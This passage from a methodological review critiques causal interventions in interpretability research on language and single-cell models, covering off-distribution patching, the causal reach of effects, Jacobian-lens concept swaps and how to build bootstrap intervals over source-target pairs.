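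| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

AlterRep moves an activation along the directions that a linear probe uses, and FGSM follows a probe's gradient. HDMI, which Khorasani and colleagues propose, follows the gradient of the model's own logit difference. In Pythia-70M, AlterRep changed the subject's number almost completely but also disturbed the other noun, while FGSM left the other noun alone but often failed to change the subject's number. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1, so a selectivity score is hard to interpret without the completeness score. HDMI's results show that a better method can reduce the tradeoff between completeness and selectivity.

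Both papers call the harmonic mean of the scores "reliability", but it doesn't measure whether a result repeats. Selectivity covers only properties that have a trained probe. The probes were trained on unedited activations, so they may be inaccurate on edited ones.

### Activations the network never produces

Patching can create an activation that no input would produce, even if every number in it comes from a real run. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that some combination of source and target will fall outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.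 They also tested three popular kinds of intervention on real models and found that all three shifted activations away from their natural distribution. Yavuz's patches could also cause such a shift, since they combine 12 neurons from one question with thousands from another.

The shift doesn't undermine a claim about the output if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. For example, a later layer may use only the sign of a coordinate, so an unusual value with the right sign has the same effect as a usual one. But the shift can activate a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway.

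In their toy network, inputs of class A have the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One of three units in the next layer computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

This is 0 for all four activations. The mean of class A minus the mean of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The other two units output 0, so the total score is 0.5, which the network classifies as A. One of the natural class A inputs has the same score. The result comes entirely from a unit that plays no part in recognising class A, although the experiment seems to show how the network recognises it.

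This misleads anyone trying to explain how the network normally tells A from B, though it doesn't matter for simply steering the network to answer "A". A patch that looks safe on the tested prompts may also change the answer in a different context. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting how far each intervention moves activations from the natural distribution. They also trained an intervention with a penalty for this shift. On synthetic data, the penalty cut the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy, though a smaller distance doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway.

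A mismatched source gives some protection here, because patching from it also mixes values from two runs. If the matched and mismatched patches move activations equally far from their usual values and do similar damage, most of that damage cancels when one effect is subtracted from the other. The effect of a hidden pathway would not cancel if only the matched patch activated it.

### Two effects that failed a stricter test

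In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied attention heads that seemed to select which calculation a model performs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to questions about clock times by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of question. Restoring the normal output of the most important head while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head. These results suggest that the head signals whether the model should add or subtract hours.

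Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. A control source with the same calculation as the target raised the source answer's log-probability by 1.338, and impossible answers also became more likely. The head evidently carried a good deal of context from the source prompt, but the comparison gives no evidence that it transferred addition specifically. Quirke gives no interval for either number, so the control's slightly larger effect shouldn't be read as a real difference.

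None of the heads Quirke tested in this way transferred a calculation cleanly, but that doesn't prove that no head could. As a positive control, Quirke added a vector known to encode a task, which raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, so the method may be unable to detect a transfer that has to override an instruction.

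The outcome measure can also make an effect look specific. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, disturbed the early or late layers of five language models and measured how much accuracy fell on solutions to maths problems and on Wikipedia text. In all five models, the gap between the maths and Wikipedia losses was larger for early layers than for late ones, which made it look as if early layers specialised in maths.

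The two kinds of text ask for different tokens, however. In the three models that Li and colleagues analysed in detail, 8% to 10% of the tokens to be predicted in the maths solutions were whitespace, compared with about 3% in Wikipedia. Leaving these out reversed the result:

| Model | Early-layer excess, all tokens | Without whitespace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.025 | −0.025 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.043 | −0.033 |
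| Gemma-2-2B | +0.042 | −0.013 |

Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a space at 70% to 91% of positions in the maths text. This raised their accuracy on whitespace from about 2% to between 79% and 95%, which made the late layers look less important for maths. Replicating the result in more models could not reveal the problem, because whitespace makes up a similar share of the same texts in every model.

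### Disruption can be a causal role

One could reply that a component with a general effect still has a causal role. Study 1 supports this, since zeroing the 12 neurons lowered the margin on both old and new questions. Quirke likewise treats the selected heads as causes of the model's performance, even though their outputs don't carry a calculation from one prompt to another. A general effect is what matters when deciding which components can be deleted to make a model smaller.

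But the claim is then that the model depends on the component, not that the component holds the answer. This claim also requires its own controls. In Study 1, replacing the neurons with their average values had almost no effect, so the model depended on their constant signal and not on its small variations. Zeroing also moved the neurons about 20 times as far from their usual values as they normally vary. These results support the conclusion that the neurons act like a fixed offset and that the model answers less confidently without it.

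## Does an intervention reach many targets, or is a weak effect spread over all of them?

Some interventions seem important because they affect many targets. Researchers call a component a hub if changing it affects thousands of others, and say that a model "broadcasts" a concept if many later computations use it. The evidence is often an average effect over targets, which can be the same whether a few targets change a lot or all of them change a little. An intervention's causal reach is the number or share of targets on which it has a repeatable effect above the noise floor. An effect is diluted if it is detectable in the average but too small to detect on any single target.

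A researcher can look for either one by arranging the effects in a table with one row per source and one column per target. In the country experiment, France's row contains the effects of its activation on the other eleven prompts.

### Two interventions with the same average

Suppose a researcher tests two interventions, A and B, on 100 targets, and the noise in each measured effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 logits. A moves 10 targets by 0.5 logits and has no effect on the other 90, while B moves all 100 by 0.05 logits, so both have a mean effect of 0.05 logits. If the noise is independent across targets, the standard error of each mean is 0.2/√100 = 0.02 logits. Both means are then 2.5 standard errors above zero, and the researcher can't distinguish A from B by their means alone.

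She then repeats the experiment with new prompts and counts the targets whose effect exceeds 0.4 logits both times. Each of the ten targets that A moves has a 69% chance of passing once and a 48% chance of passing twice. The other 90 almost never pass twice, so A's expected count is about 5. Under B, each target has a 4% chance of passing once and a 0.16% chance of passing twice, so the expected count is 0.2. Requiring a target to pass twice misses about half of A's targets. Averaging the two runs before applying the threshold would find about 8 targets for A and 0.7 for B.

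She can also correlate the two runs across the 100 targets. A's true effects have a variance of 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.0225, and the noise has a variance of 0.04, so the reliability of one run is 0.0225/0.0625 = 0.36. Any intervention that shifts every target equally, as B does, has a reliability of 0 across targets even though it has an effect. Dropping every intervention with a low split-half correlation may therefore remove the one that affects the most targets.

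B's result depends heavily on the noise being independent across targets. Targets often share noise, for instance when they all receive activations from the same few source prompts. If the noise in every pair of targets correlates at just 0.1, the standard error of the mean rises from 0.02 to 0.066, and a mean of 0.05 is no longer significant. A's large effects would still stand out on individual targets, but B's small effects can't be distinguished from an error that shifts every target the same way. The second run should therefore use new sources as well as new prompts.

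Reach also depends on measurement precision. With 125 times as many prompts per target, the noise would fall to about 0.018 logits, and a test on each target would detect B's effect 80% of the time. B's reach would rise from roughly zero to 80 targets without any change in the network. A figure for reach is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports the smallest effect it could detect on a single target.

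### Removing the row and column averages

With several sources, some targets may move whatever the researcher does to them. Subtracting the averages takes this into account:

remainder = effect − row average − column average + overall average

The row and column averages correspond to the source and target parts of the five-part equation. Suppose one source moves two targets by 0.9 and 0.3 logits, and another moves them by 0.5 and 0.3. The row averages are 0.6 and 0.4, the column averages are 0.7 and 0.3, and the overall average is 0.5. The remainder for the first source and first target is 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.1, so this source moves this target by 0.1 logits more than we would predict from the averages.

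The remainder is the pair part plus measurement error, so the researcher computes it in each of two independent runs and correlates the results. If the two remainders correlate, some sources have particular targets. If only the row averages repeat across runs, the sources differ in overall strength, as they would if each worked like B. The country table has no entry for France into France, so simple averages compare slightly different sets of countries. A least-squares fit of the row and column parts avoids this.

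A repeatable remainder can also arise when a source's strength multiplies each target's sensitivity. If one source moves the targets by 0.9 and 0.3 and a weaker one moves them by 0.3 and 0.1, the first remainder is again 0.1. But both sources move the first target three times as far as the second, so they favour it equally in relative terms.

### Three ways to summarise reach

The simplest summary is the number of targets above a threshold. Two others avoid a threshold by measuring how evenly the effects are distributed. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the absolute effects, and w is each one's share of their sum, then

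participation ratio = (Σx)² / Σx²

effective rank = exp(−Σ w ln w)

If k targets have equal effects and the rest have none, both measures equal k. They give the right answer for the true effects of A and B, but do badly with noisy ones. The table shows approximate expected values:

| Measure | A, true effects | A, measured | B, true effects | B, measured | No effect, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
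| Targets above 0.4, one run | 10 | 9.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Targets above 0.4, both runs | 10 | 4.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Participation ratio | 10 | 58 | 100 | 64 | 64 |
| Effective rank | 10 | 72 | 100 | 75 | 75 |

An intervention that does nothing appears to reach 64 or 75 targets, because noise gives every target a nonzero absolute effect. Intervention A appears to reach almost as many, because most of its total measured effect comes from noise in the 90 targets it does not affect.

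If all the effects have the same sign, a second run can correct the participation ratio. The researcher multiplies the two runs' sums to get the numerator. For the denominator, they multiply each target's two measured effects and add up the products. The numerator averages 25 for both A and B, while the denominator averages 2.5 for A and 0.25 for B, which gives ratios of 10 and 100. But the noise in the denominator has a standard deviation of about 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The correction is therefore rough for A and useless for B, where the denominator can easily be zero or negative.

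### A million edges from 20 cells

Two maps of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, use counts above a threshold. Their sources and targets are features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each of these directions is a feature. In the first map, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, removed one feature at a time in 200 cells and measured how the features in later layers changed. Two features have an edge between them if

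|d| > 0.5, where d = mean change / standard deviation of the change

consistency > 0.7, where consistency = share of cells that change in the same direction as the mean

Kendiukhov calls these cut-offs somewhat arbitrary. The first map covers 120 source features, 30 in each of four layers, chosen because they matched known biology. The second map, from *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), traces all 4,065 regularly active features in layer 5 to three later layers and contains 1,393,850 edges. The median feature had 284 edges, 72 features had more than 1,000, and the largest hub had 2,138.

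Each edge was estimated from 200 cells in the first map but only 20 in the second. When the true effect is zero, the standard error of d with n cells is about 1/√n, or 0.07 with 200 cells and 0.22 with 20. The same cut-off of 0.5 is therefore seven standard errors from zero in the first map but only 2.2 in the second. If all changes were normally distributed noise around zero, practically no pairs would pass both criteria with 200 cells, but about 2% would with 20. Each source has 3 × 4,608 = 13,824 possible targets, so we would expect about 276 edges per source from noise alone, almost the same as the median.

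This calculation probably overstates the noise. It predicts 92 chance edges per source in each layer, but the sources averaged only 63 edges to layer 17. Many features may be inactive in most cells and so not change. The two maps also have similar densities, with layer 5 features averaging 191 edges to layer 6 and 62 to layer 17 in the first map, and 171 and 63 in the second. But the first map used hand-picked features, so the densities could also match because the second has fewer real edges and more chance ones. Tracing some of the features again in 20 other cells would show how many edges repeat.

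The largest hub has edges to 15% of its possible targets, far more than 2%. That isn't conclusive either, because related features tend to change together, so one unusual cell out of 20 could push hundreds of them over the threshold. Repeating the measurements on new cells would test the hubs as well.

Kendiukhov describes the second map as a 27-fold expansion over 52,116 edges from 30 features. According to the first paper, those edges came from all 120 features, and the 30 in layer 5 had 41,684. Those 30 averaged 116 edges per feature in each target layer, compared with 114 in the second map. Features were therefore about equally connected in both maps, and the second has more edges because it has far more source features.

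An edge can also reflect a small effect. Since d divides by the variation between cells, a tiny change that is nearly the same in every cell gets a high d. In another experiment in the second paper, amplifying any of three late features pushed every tested cell towards maturity, but only by 0.001 to 0.0025 on a cosine scale. A weak effect spread over all targets could therefore produce an edge to each of them if it were consistent enough across cells, so a claim about reach also needs a minimum change in the units of the activation.

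### Counting directions instead of targets

For a whole table, researchers can apply the participation ratio and effective rank to the eigenvalues of the table multiplied by its transpose. Each eigenvalue is the amount of squared effect that belongs to one independent pattern. The result is a number of patterns, which can differ greatly from the number of targets each source reaches. For example, there is only one pattern if 100 sources all move 100 targets in the same proportions, but there are 100 patterns if each source moves one target of its own. The multiplication example above, with effects of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, has one pattern, so the effective rank gives a clearer answer here than the remainder.

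Noise inflates these numbers too. A table of pure noise with S sources and T targets has a participation ratio of about ST/(S + T). For a 100-by-100 table, the participation ratio is about 50 and the effective rank is about 61.

In practice, the choice of measure can change the result substantially. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) estimate the number of independent directions in which a change to one layer of Gemma-2-2B affects the output. They define this number as an effective rank, averaged over texts. The exact calculation required too much compute, so they scored sparse autoencoder features with an approximation to patching, counted those above a threshold and extrapolated to larger dictionaries. Their estimate was 1,990, with a bootstrap interval from 545 to 5,130. Values above 2,304 are impossible because the layer has only that many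 dimensions. The participation ratio of the same scores was about 280.

Sarkar and Deka's smallest dictionary had 328 features above the threshold because they set the threshold so that 2% of the 16,384 features would pass. They acknowledge that the much larger Gemma-2-9B also gave 328 for this reason. When they replaced the part of the autoencoder that decides which features are active with a random one, nearly every feature became active, and the count at the same threshold rose to 3,040.

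Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, instead calculated the participation ratio separately for each context. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the output was sensitive to a median of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of those available. These numbers are compatible with the higher ones from Gemma-2-2B because the sensitive directions vary with the context. If each of 100 contexts were sensitive to a different single direction, the participation ratio would be 1 in each context but 100 when calculated from the average sensitivity across contexts.

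Shafran and Geva also found that the same direction can promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another. If the contexts are the targets, such a direction can affect many of them and still have a mean effect near zero.

### One concept and sixteen functions

In a July 2026 Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argue that a language model keeps a small set of representations with wide reach, meaning that many later computations can use them. They compare this to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory of how the brain makes information available for reasoning and report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, assigns each vocabulary token a direction in each layer. They compute these directions by averaging, over 1,000 texts, how a small change in the activation would affect the model's tendency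 to produce the token now or later.

To test for broadcast, they exchanged one concept's direction for another's and asked the model different questions. After a swap from France to China, for example, the model should give China's capital, language and continent. They tested sixteen such functions, four each for countries, months, animals and number words, with twelve swaps per function. The new answer became the model's top choice in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were most common when the original concept's direction was only weakly active before the swap.

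The number of functions for which each swap succeeds is more informative about its reach than the overall success rate of 40%. The 192 cases consist of 48 swaps, each tested with four functions. The 76 successes could come from 19 swaps that worked for all four functions, which would be strong evidence of broadcast. If instead every case had an independent 40% chance of success, only about one swap in 48 would work for all four. Counting only top answers also misses swaps that make the new answer more likely without putting it first.

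Another experiment showed limits to this reach. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish, then swapped the Spanish direction for the French one while it read a question about the passage. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar over eight passages. The continuation and detection tasks serve as a control, because general damage to the model would probably have affected them too.

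The paper also compares lens directions with the rest of the activation. The researchers split each concept's representation into a part made of lens directions and a remainder, which held about 93% of the variance. In a test where the model named something it was thinking of, they swapped one part or the other, with all changes scaled to the same size. The new concept was among the top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the lens part and 5% when they swapped the remainder. On two-step questions, with 90 trials, the new answer came first 61% of the time with the lens part swapped and 28% with the remainder swapped. The 28% fell to 6% when they held the relevant lens directions at their normal values, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through those directions. These comparisons are good evidence that the lens directions matter more, but each measures only one kind of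 outcome, so they can't show how many targets an intervention reaches.

Tests on the model's weights address broadcast more directly. In the middle layers, the next MLP block amplified lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, but it did not amplify the output directions of single neurons in this way. However, amplification measures length, which, like the mean, can't distinguish large changes in a few coordinates from small changes in many. Ten coordinates that each move by 1 and 1,000 that each move by 0.1 both give a length of √10. A separate analysis of the connections to individual neurons is stronger evidence, because it found that lens directions connect more broadly as well as more strongly.

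The researchers also selected the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best copied lens directions from one token to another. Removing them left 67% of the top 25 lens tokens in place at the most affected layers, compared with 86% for random heads from the same layers, so 19 percentage points of the loss are specific to the chosen heads. Removing the chosen heads also cut the rate at which the model reported an inserted concept from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads didn't reduce it. With only five random sets, a rank-based p-value can't be lower than 1/6, but the drop in reports is large.

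### Replications in other models

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* repeated the 192-case test in three open models. Qwen3.6-27B is a standard transformer, while Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125 run some or all of their layers several times. For success rates like these, a Wilson interval is a better choice than the usual p ± 1.96 standard errors. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96, it is

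centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

| Model | Successful swaps of 192 | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76 | 40% | 33–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, double strength | 101 | 53% | 46–60% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80 | 42% | 35–49% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 73 | 38% | 31–45% |
| Ouro-2.6B, double strength | 14 | 7% | 4–11% |
| Huginn-0125 | 25 | 13% | 9–19% |

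The rates for Claude and Qwen are close, but the 95% interval for their difference runs from about −8 to +12 percentage points. The Qwen run stored only the total, so the swap may have succeeded on different categories in the two models. In Ouro, the swap worked in 33 of 48 cases for countries, 24 for animals, 16 for months and none for number words. The overall rate was 38%, but a different choice of categories could have changed it a lot.

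The intervals in the table are also too narrow for a claim about concepts in general, because they treat 192 cases built from sixteen concepts as independent. Treating Ouro's four categories as the independent units instead raises the standard error from 3.5 to about 15 percentage points. The next section covers intervals that resample concepts.

Some of the failures occur because the model doesn't know the answer. A swap to China can't produce "Beijing" in a model that doesn't know China's capital. Without any intervention, Ouro answered 42 of 64 questions correctly and Huginn 28, so Huginn's low success rate on swaps is weak evidence against broadcast. Doubling the strength helped in Claude but ruined the result in Ouro, so comparing models at a single strength can be misleading.

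In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, removing the direction of the concept in the question changed 33 of 106 correct answers across the three models. Removing an unrelated word's direction, as a control, changed none of the 106 (interval 0% to 3.5%).

A smaller test applied the lens to five models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It swapped the unspoken middle step of two-step questions, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly. The swap changed the answer to the expected new one on none of 22 questions in two sizes of GPT-2 (Wilson interval 0% to 15%) and on 18 of 37 in Qwen3-1.7B-Base (33% to 64%). The usual formula would have given GPT-2 an interval of 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that 22 questions were enough to rule out any effect.

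We don't know what causes this clear difference. The two GPT-2 models got only 8% and 17% of the questions right, so some of their correct answers may have been guesses that never used the middle step. The lens may also fit GPT-2 poorly, since its main directions captured no more of the activations' variance than chance would predict, while in Qwen they captured about twice the chance level. No question was answered correctly by all five models, so the swap rates come from different sets of questions. Each question also has only one outcome, so even the success in Qwen shows only that one later step used the swapped concept, not that many did.

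## How should bootstrap intervals over source-target pairs be built?

An interval for an average over source-target pairs should come from resampling the countries, concepts or prompts that form the pairs. Resampling the pairs themselves usually makes the interval far too narrow.

### Resampling independent data

A standard error describes how much a result would vary if someone repeated the study with new samples. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates this from a single sample by treating that sample as the population. One draws a new sample of the same size from the data with replacement, so some observations occur several times and others not at all, and recomputes the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the recomputed results estimates the standard error.

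Suppose three prompts have effects of 1, 2 and 6 logits, with a mean of 3. One resample might be 1, 6 and 6, with a mean of 4.3, and another 1, 2 and 2, with a mean of 1.7. Over all 27 possible draws, the means have a standard deviation of 1.25. The usual formula, SD/√n, gives 1.53. The bootstrap figure is lower by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is a reduction of 18% with three prompts and 4% with twelve.

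A 95% percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recomputed results. With 2,000 resamples, these are roughly the 50th and 1,950th smallest values. Drawing more resamples makes the percentiles steadier but adds no information about the population.

The same procedure works for medians, correlations and other statistics that have no simple standard error formula, as long as the resampling matches how the data were collected. Drawing single observations matches a study that sampled them independently, but the pairs in a source-target table are not sampled that way.

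### Why 132 pairs are not 132 observations

In the country experiment, France is the source in eleven effects and the target in eleven others. Choosing Belgium instead of France would have replaced all 22.

The five-part equation shows how much this matters. Here c stands for the pair part and the error together:

effect(s, t) = μ + a(s) + b(t) + c(s, t)

With M items and all M(M − 1) ordered pairs, each item is the source in M − 1 pairs and the target in M − 1 others. The sum of all the effects therefore contains each a(i) + b(i) exactly M − 1 times. Dividing by the number of pairs gives

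mean = μ + (1/M) Σ [a(i) + b(i)] + average of all c(s, t)

The sum has only M independent terms, while the last average has M(M − 1). If the items are independent of one another and the pair parts are too, it follows that

Var(mean) = (source variance + target variance + 2 × their covariance) / M + pair variance / (M(M − 1))

Suppose the source and target variances are both 0.04, their covariance is 0, and the pair variance is 0.08. For twelve countries, the first term is 0.08/12 = 0.0067 and the second is 0.08/132 = 0.0006. The standard error is √0.0073 = 0.085 logits. If the researcher instead treats the 132 effects as independent, each with a variance of 0.16, she gets a standard error of √(0.16/132) = 0.035 logits.

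Counting the correlated pairs gives the same answer. France into Japan shares its source with ten other pairs and its target with another ten, and its correlation with each of them is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. The variance of the mean is therefore 1 + 20 × 0.25 = 6 times what it would be if the pairs were independent, so the 132 pairs estimate the mean only as precisely as 22 independent pairs would.

A nominal 95% interval built from the smaller, naive standard error would contain the true mean about 58% of the time. Adding countries makes coverage worse. With 24 countries and 552 pairs, it drops to 43%, because the naive standard error falls to 0.017 while the true one falls only to 0.059. Measuring the existing pairs more precisely would hardly reduce the true standard error, which would be 0.082 for twelve countries even with no pair variance.

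The covariance can raise or lower the standard error. A country whose activation is strong as a source may also be hard to override as a target, which would make the covariance negative. A covariance of −0.02 lowers the standard error to 0.063, and +0.02 raises it to 0.103. The pair parts for France into Japan and Japan into France may also be correlated. If their correlation is r, the last term is multiplied by 1 + r.

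Some measures have no direction, such as the similarity between two models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, give the formula for this case:

Var(mean) = 4 × item variance / M + pair variance / (M(M − 1)/2)

The 4 appears because each item contributes the same amount as a source and as a target, so the source variance, target variance and covariance all equal the item variance.

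### Resampling the items

The item bootstrap goes as follows:

1. Draw M items at random, with replacement, from the M items in the study.
2. Form every ordered pair of two draws and look up its measured effect. An item drawn twice contributes its pairs twice.
3. Drop the pairs in which both draws are the same item.
4. Recompute the whole reported statistic, including any normalisation, ranking or exclusion rule.
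5. Repeat a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

With four countries, a bootstrap sample might be France, France, Japan and Peru. These four draws form twelve ordered pairs, two of which have France as both source and target. The other ten are France into Japan, Japan into France, France into Peru and Peru into France, twice each, plus Japan into Peru and Peru into Japan, once each. This requires no new runs of the network.

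A pair that matches a country with itself, such as France into France, has to be excluded because its effect is zero by construction. Resamples of twelve countries contain eleven such pairs on average, and keeping them would pull the resampled means towards zero.

In the twelve-country example, this procedure gives an average standard error of about 0.08, close to the correct 0.085, because two errors roughly cancel. It somewhat underestimates the variation between countries, since there are only twelve, and overestimates the pair noise, for a reason explained below.

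Recomputing the whole statistic matters most when it is more complicated than a mean. Tieman and Markou tested whether language models that produce text in different ways are less likely to give the same wrong answer. They studied 38 models and did not change any activations, but their data also consist of overlapping pairs, with each model in 37 of the 703 pairs. Their statistic is a rank correlation that controls for several other variables. In each resample, they drew 38 models, rebuilt the pairs and recomputed the correlation, including the controls.

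Duplicated items in a bootstrap sample can bias a statistic that splits the data. For example, if a researcher computes split-half reliability on resampled prompts and two copies of the same prompt land in different halves, the halves share noise and the reliability comes out too high. Assigning all copies of a prompt to the same half prevents this.

### Separate pools of sources and targets

Often the sources and targets are different kinds of thing, such as twelve steering directions and 100 prompts. With S sources, T targets and every combination measured, the variance is

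Var(mean) = source variance / S + target variance / T + pair variance / (S × T)

The two-way version of the bootstrap, called the pigeonhole bootstrap, draws S sources and, independently, T targets. It then uses every cell that pairs a drawn source with a drawn target, counting each cell as many times as its pair occurs. There are no self-pairs to drop. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2018), in *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering*, credit the idea to McCullagh (2000) and an earlier analysis to Owen (2007).

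With the same variances as before, the standard error for 12 directions and 100 prompts is 0.062. Resampling only the prompts, as is usual in benchmark evaluations, would give 0.022. Resampling only the directions would give 0.058, so also resampling the prompts makes little difference here. Increasing the number of prompts to 1,000 would lower the standard error only to 0.058, whereas doubling the number of directions to 24 would lower it to 0.046.

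Resampling one side is enough when the claim concerns only these twelve directions, since only the prompts are then a sample. It is also enough when one side contributes so little variance that leaving it out changes nothing, or when no two directions share prompts. In the last case, the researcher resamples directions and keeps each direction's prompts with it.

### When the items have no effect of their own

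Davezies and colleagues prove that the pigeonhole bootstrap works for means and for many nonlinear estimators as the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller, grows. They assume that any reordering of the rows or columns is equally likely, and that cells that share no row or column are independent. Countries meet the first condition if the researcher chose them at random, but successive points in a training run do not.

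*Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* (Menzel, 2017) examines the case where the source and target variances are zero. A simple scheme that resamples estimated row, column and pair parts then gives three times the correct variance, so intervals are about 1.7 times as wide as they should be. Pair noise still makes the row averages differ slightly, and the bootstrap counts these differences as variation between sources. It likewise counts differences between column averages as variation between targets. These two errors and the pair noise itself each contribute a third of the inflated variance. Menzel notes that resampling whole rows and columns has similar problems.

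McCullagh had shown in 2000 that this overestimate has no simple fix. As Menzel summarises the argument, any scheme that resamples the original values gives a variance estimate that is a non-negative quadratic function of the data, and no such function is correct in every case. This doesn't contradict Davezies and colleagues, because the overestimate affects only the pair term, which becomes negligible in large samples if the items have any effect of their own. For twelve countries with the variances above, the pair term is 8% of the total variance, so tripling it would raise the standard error by only 8%.

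Sources and targets can interact without either having an average effect. Suppose each effect is the product of a source's strength and a target's sensitivity, and both are negative as often as positive. Every row and column then averages about zero, so the usual checks show no item effects. The mean of the whole table is the average strength times the average sensitivity. A product of two normally distributed numbers isn't normally distributed, so the usual intervals are wrong.

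This could happen with steering, since the same direction can promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another. Menzel proves that no procedure can be accurate uniformly over all such cases, but also gives two procedures that are safe when combined, though they produce wider intervals. The problem does not arise if either the average strength or the average sensitivity is clearly different from zero.

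### How well the intervals work in simulations

Gueyap Kounga (2026), in *Nonseparable Dyadic Regression*, tested the item bootstrap on simulated data of the kind economists use to study trade between countries. The task was to estimate one point of a probability distribution from all ordered pairs of 100 items. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value:

| Correlation between pairs that share an item | Formula for independent pairs | Item bootstrap |
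|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| 0.02 | 0.795 | 0.965 |
| 0.05 | 0.695 | 0.985 |
| 0.10 | 0.520 | 0.950 |
| 0.33 | 0.338 | 0.940 |

Even a correlation of 0.05, small enough to overlook in a table of effects, made the independence formula's intervals miss the true value almost a third of the time. As in the country example, more data made coverage worse. At a correlation of 0.33, it fell from 0.42 with 50 items to 0.29 with 200.

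The item bootstrap's intervals were too wide when pairs were independent, as the theory predicts. With strong dependence they were slightly too narrow, with coverage of 0.90 at 200 items, and adding items did not improve coverage. Each bootstrap figure comes from 200 simulations and has a standard error of about 0.02 or less, so small differences between rows could be simulation noise.

In a test closer to their own data, Tieman and Markou simulated 300 datasets with no true association and the same amount of model-level variation that they had measured. Their 95% intervals excluded zero in nine datasets (3.0%), compared with an expected 15, a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations. The intervals are therefore either about right or slightly too wide.

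In that study, model-level variation accounted for 58.6% of the variance in the ranked measure of how differently two models write, and 61% to 85% of the variance in how often they share wrong answers. With a model-level share of 58.6%, a simple mean over the 703 pairs would be about as precise as a mean over 32 independent pairs.

In real trade data covering 119 economies and 13,221 ordered pairs, Gueyap Kounga found that the item bootstrap gave standard errors 2.8 to 3.1 times those of the independence formula. About 6% of the possible pairs were missing because the recorded trade was zero or absent. Inclusion therefore depended on the outcome, which the bootstrap can't correct for, and Gueyap Kounga does not claim correct coverage for these intervals. A patching study has the same problem if it drops pairs with a small logit gap or pairs the model answered wrongly, because resampling the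 remaining pairs gives no information about the excluded ones.

Dependence also affects cross-validation. Suppose a researcher fits a model that predicts effects from properties of the countries. If she holds out France into Japan but trains on France into Peru, the training data contain part of the held-out pair's noise. In Gueyap Kounga's simulations with 50 items, training on pairs that shared an item with the held-out pair led to too little smoothing (a bandwidth of 0.183, when the best was 0.382) and about 40% more squared error. Leaving out every pair that involved either held-out item gave a bandwidth of 0.381.

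### Fixed or sampled items

Whether to resample an item depends on the claim. If the twelve countries stand for countries in general, they are a sample and should be resampled. If the claim is only about these twelve, the source, target and pair effects are constants, and only the error varies. Suppose the pair variance is 0.08, of which 0.03 is error from the choice of wording, and the wording is chosen independently for each pair. The standard error for these twelve countries is then √(0.03/132) = 0.015, compared with 0.085 for countries in general.

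A wording used for every pair is a shared item, so its effect can't average out over countries. The researcher needs several wordings to estimate that effect.

For a single benchmark, Tieman and Markou build the interval by resampling the 38 models. Their headline result is the average correlation across ten benchmarks, −0.216, with an interval from −0.309 to −0.122. This interval reflects only the variation between benchmarks. All ten correlations use the same 38 models and the same measure of how differently they write, so their errors are probably related. The interval therefore supports a claim about new benchmarks for these models, but not about new models. To cover both, one could resample the models, use the same resampled set for all ten benchmarks, and resample the benchmarks too.

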